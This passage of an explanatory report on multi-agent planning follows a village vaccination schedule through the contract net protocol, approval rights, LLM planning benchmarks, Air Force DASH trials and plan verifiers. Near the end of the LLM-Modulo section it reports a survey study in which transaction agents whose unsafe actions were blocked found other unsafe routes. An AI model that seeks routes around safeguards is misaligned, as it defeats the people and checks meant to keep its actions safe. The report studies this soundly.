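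This limit applies to the worst case, but experience with real planners is consistent with it. *An approach to multi-agent planning with incomplete information* (2015) describes a planner called Planning First that measures coupling as the average share of an agent's actions that are public. The planner works well when that share is low and does worse as it rises. Brafman and Domshlak also say that dividing the work is pointless if one agent's own problem is about as large as the whole, because a single planner will probably do better.

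In the vaccination case, the council's road closure affects the officer's trips to C. The officer and the depot affect each other because the depot can't service truck 1 while the officer is using it. The council and the depot don't affect each other, so the dependencies form a chain with the officer in the middle.

To keep it a chain, the officer has to say who must meet each need and by when. In the first version of Brafman and Domshlak's method, an agent announces only what it will do and when, and the others must work out between them who supplies what it needs. That links every possible supplier to every other, and here would link the council to the depot. In the improved version, each commitment includes the supplier and the time, as in "I will drive to C on day 3, and I need the council to have opened the road by then." The council can then check its own part without talking to the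 depot. In a large group, this change can reduce ω from a number that grows with the group to 1.

A campaign with three hundred village councils could still have simple dependencies, because each council would deal only with the officer. But the officer would need hundreds of coordination points, which would make δ large, and δ is in the exponent. Under the formula, planning is therefore easier with several district officers who each handle a few villages, as long as they don't all compete for the same trucks.

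### What the three parties have to share

Applied to the vaccination plan, the definitions sort the facts as follows:

| Fact | Who knows it | Who else's step depends on it | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to C is closed on days 1 and 2 | Council | Officer's (sending a team to C) | Yes |
| Why the road is closed | Council | Nobody's | No |
| Truck 1 is away on days 4 and 5 | Depot's AI system | Officer's (any trip by team 1) | Yes |
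| Truck 1's maintenance records | Depot's AI system | Nobody's | No |
| When team 1 will return truck 1 | Officer | Depot's (servicing the truck) | Yes |
| Village figures and vaccinations per day | Officer | Nobody's | Only with parties that write drafts |

The last row shows a limit of the formal definition, because writing a plan takes more shared knowledge than carrying it out. The number of people living in B counts as private, since nothing the council or the depot does depends on it, but neither could write a full schedule without knowing it.

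The two missing facts narrow the possible schedules from 24 to one. Suppose that only one team visits each village. B must then share a team with either A or C (2 choices), and that team can visit its two villages in either order (2). The other team has a single three-day village and can start on day 1, 2 or 3 (3). Either truck can carry either team's workload (2). That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 schedules that fit the officer's figures. Of these, 10 are compatible with the road closure and 4 with the truck's service, but only one is compatible with both, so two short messages sharing those facts would be enough to find it.

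As before, nobody knows which messages to send. One remedy is for the officer to circulate the kinds of step the plan may contain, such as "drive a team to a village", before writing any schedule. The council can then consider whether it knows of anything that could stop such a step, which is much easier than deciding whether it knows anything relevant to a vaccination campaign.

### Announcing, bidding and awarding

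Someone must also decide who does what. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a method for networks of computers that share no memory, modelled on how firms put work out to tender. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the one that takes it on is its contractor. The same computer can be the manager for one task and the contractor for another.

1. The manager announces the task. The message briefly describes the work, states who is eligible and what a bid must contain, and sets a deadline.
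2. Each eligible computer ranks the task against others it has heard about. When it is free, it bids on one that suits it and describes only the abilities that matter for that task.
3. The manager ranks the bids. It can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait for the deadline and take the best. If nobody bids, it can announce the task again.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

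Smith tried this in a simulated network that tracked road traffic. Each manager had computing power but no sensors, and selected contractors with varied sensors spread over its area. The contractors, which were sensor stations, selected the nearest manager to avoid communication problems. Each side could choose by its own standard, so nobody had to define one measure of a good match for the whole network.

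A computer can decline a task by not bidding. Since silence could mean several things, the manager can request an immediate answer, and a computer can then report that it is busy, ineligible or giving priority to other work. A computer that bids must accept the task if it wins, because Smith wanted to avoid the extra messages that refusals would require. It can refuse an assigned task, with a reason, only if the manager skips the bidding and sends the task directly.

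Suppose the officer announces the job of carrying a team to a village for three days in a row and asks bidders to list the days each truck is free. The depot's bid will reveal the service appointment, which the officer didn't know about. But the road closure will stay hidden, because only the council knows about it, and the eligibility rule that reduces the number of messages also excludes the council, which has no truck.

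The contract net awards tasks one by one, and a sensible award can spoil the rest of the plan. If the officer announces village B first, the depot's AI system might reasonably offer truck 1 for days 1 and 2. Truck 1 then has one free day left before its service. Truck 2 has five, but A and C need six between them, so one village of 450 people gets no full visit. A central planner would never send truck 1 to B, because it would collect the facts and compare all 24 schedules before assigning the steps.

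The contract net can also keep running if any single computer fails. A manager can notice that a contractor has failed and announce its task again, and newcomers can join by listening for announcements. A central planner also needs the authority to assign every step, which nobody in the vaccination case has. Smith recommended his method for work that splits into large, fairly independent tasks, which Brafman and Domshlak would call loosely coupled. The visits to the three villages are not independent in this way because they share two trucks. For such a small schedule, bidding is useful for finding out what the depot can offer, but it is a poor way to settle the order of visits.

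### Who may propose, edit, veto and approve

An award settles who does a task, but not who may change the plan. The parties can settle that in a small table before anyone writes a draft:

| Party | May propose | May edit | May veto | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health officer | Any change | Teams and order of villages | Any schedule that misses people | The plan as a whole |
| Village council | Any change | Road dates | Any trip on a closed road | Statements about the road |
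| Depot's AI system | Any change | Truck dates | Any trip with an unavailable truck | Use of its trucks |

The right to propose is broad because a bad proposal wastes little more than the time it takes to reject it, but vetoes are narrow. The council can block a trip on a closed road, but it cannot delay the campaign just because it wants C to come first. Each party is responsible for what it approves, so it approves only what it can answer for. As Smith's managers found, it also helps to agree on what silence means, because a depot that has not replied has not necessarily released its trucks.

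Armed forces already separate the right to propose from the right to approve. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a US trial from May 2026 in which AI tools helped officers prepare options involving aircraft, satellites and computer networks. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, explained that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation. The manager prepares options for a commander who has that authority.

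### How well AI systems draft plans

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) overturned the conclusion of several influential studies that LLMs could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. Until recently, most researchers would have advised against letting an LLM write the schedule because of those studies. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The domains included stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages by truck. Each LLM had one attempt per task, and a program called a verifier checked its plan against formally stated rules. In a second round, they replaced all meaningful names with random strings.

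| Planner | Tasks solved (of 360) | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's lead came from a few domains with repetitive plans. In one, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In the delivery domain, which is the closest to the vaccination plan, Gemini solved 30 and Scorpion Maidu solved 33. In a domain where planetary rovers have to divide the measurements among themselves, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

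The LLMs also needed large clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and typically took only seconds. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, but Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking problems of increasing size. Their abstract describes near-perfect tracking of the shortest possible plans, but in one series of problems the model found a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan 21% of the time. When two of the blocks it needed stood in the same tower, so that work on one could interfere with work on the other, it found a shortest plan for 10% of problems.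 The classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

LLMs can also help a classical planner to find shortest plans. In the system that Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, describe, the LLM writes a formula for estimating how many steps remain, together with a proof that the estimate is never too high. A standard search method, A*, then uses the formula to find a plan, and the proof guarantees that no shorter plan exists. For a lift, the estimate is

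2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, each of whom has to get in and out, R is the number already riding, who only have to get out, and F is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to take the LLM's word for it. With formulas by GPT-5.6 Sol, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the best existing planner of this kind. Once the formula exists, new tasks in the same domain need no further help from the LLM.

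A drafter should also be able to report that no plan will work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among its fifty, and the LLMs recognised them as impossible in fewer than 10% of attempts. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but the best result was only 40% when agents acted step by step, mostly without checking the current state first. Some of the four models were already old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones may well do better. If truck 2 were also due for service, no schedule could reach all 1,200 people, but a drafter that rarely recognises impossible tasks would probably still give the officer a schedule.

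In all these tests, the planner could get a full description of the problem, but an LLM in the officer's place could not. Even if it reasoned without mistakes, it could write any of the 24 schedules, and 23 of them would be wrong.

### The US Air Force trials

The US Air Force compared people and AI systems at drafting military plans in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, in 2025, software teams had two weeks to build tools for matching weapons to targets. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general who said that AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds,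 while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three.

Some of the AI plans would not have worked. According to the general, the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The official account says the software was as accurate as people. Both could be true if the human plans also had faults, but neither account gives error rates for both the AI and the human plans. In one case, according to the official account, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

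In the third trial, later that year, the teams had to draft whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

That comparison favours the AI system. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately taken the human planners outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners also had to work with unfamiliar, unclassified data, while the company behind the 97% figure had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software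 could use it. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme.

The published accounts leave out how many plans the judges scored, who the judges were and whether they knew which plans came from people. They also omit the other AI systems' scores, so 97% is the best of several results, not a typical one. Later trials have not filled these gaps. In the May 2026 trial, the organisers chained three AI tools, and one captain said the team could now finish five or six assignments in the time it had needed for one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that analysis of the results was still under way.

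None of the accounts includes how long people needed to review the options, which may matter more than how fast the machines produced them. At one minute each, 6,000 options would take 100 hours to review, so keeping up with one company's tool would take 100 people. If checking an option took as long as the human staff needed to write one, a little over five minutes, the review would take about 533 hours. Skipping it would be risky even with a very good system, because at 97% validity, 180 of the 6,000 options would be faulty and unmarked. A verifier could remove some of these, but only those that break a written rule. If there were only three options for each of the 20 problems, one person could review them all in an hour at one minute each.

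### A few drafts, made separately

Three drafts can be much more likely than one to include a valid plan, provided that they don't all fail together. In the third Air Force trial, people's plans were valid 48% of the time. If three drafters with that success rate work independently, the chance of at least one valid plan is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. If their drafts always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 48%.

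Most real groups fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all three drafts share the same fate with probability r and are otherwise independent. The chance of at least one valid plan is then

0.48r + 0.86(1 − r)

and r is also the correlation between any two drafts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts are not plans, but if the same figures applied, three people (r = 0.2) would have a 78% chance of producing a valid plan, and three LLMs with the same individual success rate only 57%.

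This is the main reason for parties to write their drafts before discussing them. Anyone who has seen the officer's schedule, with team 2 in C on day 1, is likely to start from it and keep whatever they have no reason to question. Discussion can then raise r without improving any draft. The LLM teams that compromised with their own experts suggest that this is a real risk, although that experiment did not compare drafting before and after discussion.

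Using LLMs from different companies does not reliably produce different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, but also that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so the best drafters may be the least varied. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The gain from replacing a single judge with a group of models was largest (10 percentage points) when the group's errors were least like the judge's, and smallest (3 points) when they were most like the judge's. The experiment covered only six combinations, but the results suggest comparing models' mistakes rather than relying on who developed them.

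Somebody also has to recognise the valid draft, and voting is a poor way to do it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

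In the vaccination case, the parties' different knowledge is a better source of variety than different models. Suppose the officer shares the village figures, and each drafter picks at random among the schedules that fit what it knows. Three drafts based on the officer's figures alone have a 12% chance of including the schedule that works. If the officer, the council and the depot's AI system write one draft each, the chance rises to 35%, because the council chooses among only 10 schedules and the depot's system among only 4.

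The extra drafts take little work for such a small schedule, and one party can still write the final version. They are useful even when all three drafts fail. The council's draft will never have a team in C before day 3, and the depot's will never use truck 1 after day 3. An officer who compares them with the first draft can see both differences and ask about them.

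## Checking proposals against constraints and resources

Once the officer has asked about the differences between the three drafts, the parties can check any schedule against all the facts: the village figures, the closed road and truck 1's service dates. Some conditions are hard constraints, which a plan must meet to be acceptable. For example, no team may drive on a closed road, and all 1,200 people must be vaccinated within five days. Others are soft constraints, preferences that a plan should meet where it can, such as the council's wish for village C to go first.

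A verifier suits hard constraints because it always gives the same verdict on the same plan. Soft constraints usually need a critic, a person or AI model that judges a plan by reading it. It makes sense to run the verifiers first, so that critics don't spend time on plans that break a hard constraint.

### Simulating the plan

The standard verifier in automated planning is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, explain that they built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It reads the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which grew out of STRIPS and splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. VAL then carries out the plan on paper:

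1. Check that every precondition of the next action is among the current facts.
2. Update the facts using the action's delete and add lists.
3. Repeat until the plan ends.
4. Check that the final facts include the goal.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A planner may have to search an enormous number of possibilities, but a finished plan has a limited number of steps. Fox and Long (2003) point out in *PDDL2.1* that simulating those steps is enough to check a plan in the basic versions of the planning language.

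The officer's first draft fails twice in the simulation when all the facts are pooled. Team 2's drive to C on day 1 requires an open road, but the road is closed. Team 1's drive to B on day 4 requires truck 1 to be working, but it is in the workshop. The same draft would pass if the files contained only the officer's figures.

Rejecting a plan without explanation gives the planner little help in fixing it. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine with a complicated precondition for starting up, where the only problem is that nobody has switched it on. They therefore extended VAL to list the facts that would have to change to satisfy each failed precondition, and to show whether all of them must change or just one. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system, uses the same type of verifier and feeds back into planning the number of the failing step, the conditions missing at that point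 and the goals still unmet.

For the first draft, the advice would be that the road to C must be open on day 1 and truck 1 must be working on day 4. The officer would still have to decide whether to make each condition true or change the schedule. Working out how to meet a missing condition can, in the worst case, be as hard as planning from scratch.

### Comparing demand with supply

Simulation reveals a missing truck only when it reaches a step that needs the truck. A resource profile compares what the plan uses each day with what is available, across the whole week. The trucks supply 3 + 5 = 8 team-days and the villages need 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so there is no slack.

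The table shows this check for the first draft. Each cell gives the number needed, then the number available. For the road, "available" means open to a team that day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | **1 / 0** | 5 / 3 |
| Truck 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 5 |
| Both trucks | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 |
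| Road to C | **1 / 0** | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 |

The draft fails in two places: it uses truck 1 on days 4 and 5, and it uses the road on days 1 and 2. But the combined row for both trucks balances every day, so an officer who only counted trucks would approve the draft. The totals for the road also balance, although the days are wrong. A resource check therefore needs a separate row for each truck, road or specialist that has its own timetable.

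A truck is either free or not, so counting by the day is enough. Other resources rise and fall continuously. Howey and colleagues used VAL in planning for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while its activities drained it. The charge had to stay above a minimum at every moment, so a check at the start and end of each activity would not do. One of their sample conditions is

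t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1, so VAL has to check whether the curve crosses zero anywhere between the start and the end. A plan that must keep a box of vaccine cold all day would need the same kind of check.

### Testing deadlines

Plans also contain limits on the time between events, such as "B takes at least two days" or "the truck must be back by the evening of day 3". A simple temporal network is a set of events with limits of this kind, each written in the form

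tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ w

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the times of two events and w is a number. In the network's distance graph, every event is a point, and every limit is an arrow from i to j with the weight w. The limits are consistent, meaning that some set of times meets them all, exactly when the graph has no negative cycle. A negative cycle is a round trip along the arrows whose weights add up to less than zero.

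Three events are enough to show the conflict over truck 1. Let S be the start of the campaign, A the moment team 1 finishes in village A, and B the moment it finishes in village B. The first draft and the service date impose three limits, in days:

| Limit | In standard form | Arrow and weight |
|---|---|---|
| Village A takes at least three days | t_S − t_A ≤ −3 | A to S, −3 |
| Village B takes at least two more | t_A − t_B ≤ −2 | B to A, −2 |
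| Truck 1 is due in the workshop after day 3 | t_B − t_S ≤ 3 | S to B, 3 |

The round trip from S to B to A and back to S has weight 3 − 2 − 3 = −2, so no set of times can satisfy all three limits. If we add the limits together, each time appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side cancels and leaves 0 ≤ −2, which is false.

If the depot postponed the service until after day 5, the last weight would be 5 and the round trip would add up to 0. The limits would then be consistent, and they could be met by setting each event's time to its shortest distance from S, which gives t_B = 5 and t_A = 5 − 2 = 3. This method works in any network without a negative cycle, provided that every event can be reached from S by following arrows. It works because the shortest route to j is never longer than the shortest route to i plus the weight w of the arrow from i to j, which is the limit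 tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ w.

A negative cycle also shows a group who has to talk to whom. The two durations come from the officer and the deadline from the depot, so those two parties can discuss the problem without the council. The weight of −2 means that they are two days short. Each network takes the order of the visits as given, so the parties have to check two networks to compare "A before B" with "B before A".

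### Checking rules about order

Some rules apply to the whole course of a plan, such as "a team stays in a village until it has finished there". Model checking, a method that engineers developed for testing hardware and software, can handle these. It represents the plan as a set of states joined by steps, and labels each state with the facts that hold in it. The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

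- **G p:** p holds in every state from now on.
- **F p:** p holds in some state, now or later.
- **p U q:** p holds until q does, and q does eventually hold.

For team 1 in village A, the rule is

G (in A → (in A U A finished))

or in words: whenever team 1 is in A, it stays there until A is finished. The model checker looks for a path through the states that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns the path as a counterexample, which works like VAL's advice because it shows the planner where things go wrong.

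Model checking is most useful when work goes on in parallel, because it covers every order in which the steps could happen, while a simulation follows only one. In the first draft, team 1 has four steps (drive to A, vaccinate, drive to B, vaccinate) and team 2 has two. If the plan fixes only the order within each team, the six steps can happen in 15 different orders.

LTL doesn't represent calendar dates. "F (C finished)" is true whether a plan finishes C on day 5 or day 50. Deadlines belong in a temporal network and quantities in a resource profile, so a real plan usually needs several verifiers.

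### Letting people state their own constraints

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people who don't write temporal logic, such as health officers and village councils, type their constraints in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. An LLM translates the hard constraints into linear temporal logic, and the system turns the result back into plain words so that the user can confirm it. Another LLM writes three candidate plans. A model checker tests the plans against the hard constraints, and an LLM critic rates each plan from one to five stars on the soft ones, with an explanation.

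Twelve people used four versions of the system to plan a family trip to Venice, a wedding or a dinner party. They found the version with both hard and soft constraints more useful and satisfying than the version with neither, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections. They rated the version with only hard constraints lower, partly because each check took about three minutes and the rules were all-or-nothing. The version with only soft constraints required more rounds of corrections than the full system, but its ratings were not significantly different. With so few participants, a real difference in ratings could easily have gone undetected.

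The participants tolerated a missed preference but were much less forgiving of a missed hard rule, and one called a single missed rule "a deal breaker". Half of them ran into a failed hard check, in which the system had either misread a rule or overlooked a violation. Participants also put little trust in the star ratings. One got a five-star plan that broke hard rules, and others found the explanations wordy or thought they were just opinion.

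Lee and colleagues also observed six professionals, including a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience. The professionals relied mainly on hard constraints, and two wanted to see the list of broken rules before the plan itself. The study suggests that critics should point to particular constraints instead of giving grades. For example, a critic could tell the officer "C does not go first, although the council asked for this" rather than rate the plan four stars, so that the officer knows which request the plan doesn't meet.

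Many of the professionals' rules did not fit linear temporal logic (LTL), including a budget limit of $3,500, a minimum of one faculty speaker, and a month's allowance for permits. Lee and colleagues note that simple temporal networks would suit some of the timing rules better. When a rule falls outside what the verifier can express, they recommend telling the user which part the verifier has proved and which part is only an estimate.

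### Proposals from a model, verdicts from a verifier

Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University combined these kinds of check into a general design called LLM-Modulo. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop:

1. An LLM reads the problem and guesses a plan.
2. LLMs translate the plan into the format that each checker needs.
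3. Verifiers test the hard constraints, and critics, which may themselves be LLMs, judge the soft ones.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the LLM guesses again.
5. The loop ends when every verifier accepts the plan.

The feedback can be a plain "no", one error, a full list of errors or a suggested alternative. People help to write the rules for each type of problem and to clarify each new problem, but they don't do the repeated prompting. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this would take too much of people's time, and that someone who knows the answer may unwittingly steer the model towards it.

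On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked when it planned alone. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan verifier VAL, it solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of block-stacking problems with misleading names, because it rarely guessed anything close to a workable plan and VAL, which rejected wrong plans, could not supply correct ones.

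The claim in the paper's title no longer holds. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the best LLM solved slightly more problems than the best classical planner. They still ran VAL on every plan and discarded those that failed, because LLMs, unlike classical planners, don't guarantee valid plans. A better model needs fewer rounds in LLM-Modulo, but the framework still needs the verifier to guarantee that a plan is valid.

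Outside tools do not help much if the model cannot state the problem correctly. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, on a puzzle in which a player pushes one box along a straight corridor. Performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. It improved only modestly when the models wrote just the PDDL problem file, which a validator checked and a classical planner solved. Any classical planner can solve a corridor with one box, so the remaining errors probably arose when the models described the corridor or passed on the planner's answer.

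Blocking bad steps is also not enough to produce good plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. The safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey gives most of its main findings the lowest rating for certainty. Still, the result suggests that a loop should measure how many good plans it produces as well as how many bad ones it stops.

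Kambhampati and colleagues also describe an arrangement from NASA mission planning that suits a collective well. No single checker, human or automated, can approve the whole plan. Each can only issue a "no objection" certificate for the part of the plan it checks. In the vaccination case, the council could issue a certificate for the road and the depot's AI system could issue one for the trucks, so that the officer knows what each approval covers.

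### AI models as checkers

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a model that writes a plan cannot also check it. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and criticising its own answers made its results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

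Later work at Google DeepMind had much better results. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, check it and try again up to ten times. They compared this with the same loop using verdicts from VAL instead of the model's own.

| Problems | First plan correct | After self-critique | With VAL's verdicts |
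|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Block-stacking, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder deliveries | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

In the top row, the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. Without voting it reached 85.5%.

Most of the gain came from making the model check plans step by step, as VAL does. Under the full instructions, the model took each action in turn, looked up its preconditions, tested them and wrote down the resulting state. On a separate set of block-stacking problems, this raised accuracy from about 56% to about 80%. With only a general request to verify the plan, and without these instructions or the formal rules, accuracy rose by just over one percentage point.

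The model often approved faulty plans but very rarely rejected sound ones. A group that uses such a critic can therefore take its objections seriously, but should put less weight on its approval.

Newer models can classify small plans as valid or invalid almost perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time when it judged plans directly. When it instead translated each plan and its goal into formal language for a model checker to test, the process took three times as long and produced no result for 6.87% of plans. It was right on 95.89% of the rest, or about 89% of all plans.

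The formal route thus made more mistakes than the model's own judgement. The model checker itself makes none, so the errors came from the translation. A verifier is the better choice when the rules already exist in formal language, as they do for VAL. If somebody has to translate them first, a strong model's direct verdict may be more accurate, although at 99.59% accuracy it would still misjudge about 25 plans in 6,000. Translation still has the advantage of leaving a written rule that other parties can inspect.

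### Writing the check together with the step

If an early step goes wrong, a check on the finished plan catches the error late. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes tests for each step along with the step itself. Some tests are short programs that check, for instance, whether an output has the right format. Others are instructions for an LLM that judges the output. A step must pass all its tests before the next one begins. If the agent doing the work fails three times, the planner writes a new plan.

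These tests worked better than general-purpose checking. With GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carrying out the steps, VeriMAP solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. A similar system, whose checker judged each step only against its instructions, solved 29.0%.

VeriMAP's benefit over a single agent varied widely. GPT-4.1 alone solved 40.8% of the olympiad problems, only 0.4 points less than VeriMAP. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4%, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone, but on a set of fairly easy programming tasks it solved 89.0%, compared with 95.5% for o3 alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a problem, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it. By late 2026, all of these models were well behind the best ones.

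VeriMAP's planner writes both the step and its test, so any misunderstanding it has affects both. An officer who doesn't know about the road closure would write "team 2 drives to C on day 1" and test whether the truck has fuel. In a collective, a different party can write the test. If the council supplies the test for every trip to C and the depot's AI system supplies the test for every use of a truck, the tests include knowledge that the author of the draft lacks.

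### What a passing verdict leaves out

A verifier can only prove that a plan is correct according to the model of the world in its files. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), like other research that tests LLMs with VAL, treats those files as the "ground truth". This is reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers invented the world and the files describe it completely. No file describes three real villages completely, and a bad plan can pass every check in three ways.

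**A constraint is missing.** The officer's first draft passes the check because the officer's files contain no condition about the road. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) uses a PDDL validator to help work out what plan an emergency team has agreed on. It warns that a specification may leave out constraints that people take for granted. Even the professionals who tried U-Define could not recall all their own rules, because they had followed them for so long that they applied them on "autopilot".

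A plan can pass the check and still break a user's rule if the system mistranslates the rule into a formula. One U-Define user required that the cook get at least one snack during the cooking. The system's formula required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a plan that served it after dinner would pass. Four of the 36 translated rules that Lee and colleagues examined had lost an "and" or an "or" in this way. The same error could reduce "team 1 stays in A until A is finished" to "A is finished at some point", which would let the team leave halfway through and come back later.

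How often this happens depends on how much there is to translate. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a finished domain file and had them translate only the goal. The models handled 92–96% of 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, but each model still wrote a formal version of two to four of these 45. A verifier would then check the plan against a goal nobody had asked for. Dantas and colleagues cite much lower accuracy for translation into PDDL on another benchmark, where only 24.8–34.2% of translations kept the right meaning.

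**A fact is out of date.** Suppose the depot moves truck 1's service forward to days 3 and 4 after sending the service dates to the officer. Every check still passes, and running the verifier again would give the same result, because the files still contain the old dates.

A second AI model working from the same files is unlikely to notice any of these errors. A party with different knowledge can, if it sees more than the schedule. The officer could send each step with its conditions in plain words: "Team 2 drives to C on day 1. This requires truck 2 to be in working order." The council can see at once that the list doesn't mention the road. The depot's AI system can compare the service dates with its current calendar, which is easier if each fact comes with its source and the date somebody last confirmed it. When a rule has been translated into a formula, the person who stated it can look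 at an example the formula allows, such as the snack after dinner. This is often easier than reading the formula. These checks won't catch an error that no party knows enough to recognise.

Even a plan that is valid in the real world may not be a good one. Howey and colleagues point out that people's goals can be political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change, and that no planning language can express them all. In the vaccination case, any schedule that reaches everyone must use all eight available team-days. A day lost to heavy rain would leave 300 people unvaccinated if it fell on days 1 to 3, when both teams are working, and 150 if it fell on day 4 or 5. No verifier would flag this risk, because no rule requires a reserve, but a critic might well do so.

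The critics can do little to improve the plan, however, because only one schedule respects both the road closure and the service dates. The council cannot have C go first, and the officer cannot have a spare day, unless somebody loosens a hard constraint. For example, the depot could postpone the service, or the officer could allow a sixth day. The critics cannot make that choice, because it belongs to the party with authority over the constraint.

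## Revising one another's drafts

The checks find two faults in the officer's first draft. The council knows about one and the depot's AI system knows about the other. In this case, if each repairs the fault it knows about, the two repairs together create a new fault that neither would create alone.

### Comments, edits and rewrites

The lightest way to revise a draft is to comment on a problem and leave the change to someone else. A party can also edit one step directly, rewrite one part of the plan (such as everything team 2 does), or rewrite the whole plan.

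Comments and edits carry different information. If the council comments that the road to C is closed on days 1 and 2, the officer learns about the constraint but still has to work out a new schedule. If the council just moves C to days 3–5, anyone who later wants to shift C can't tell whether the council needed day 3 or merely preferred it.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* describes AMBIPOM, a prototype in which a user and an LLM revise a plan graph together, and sorts revisions along three axes:

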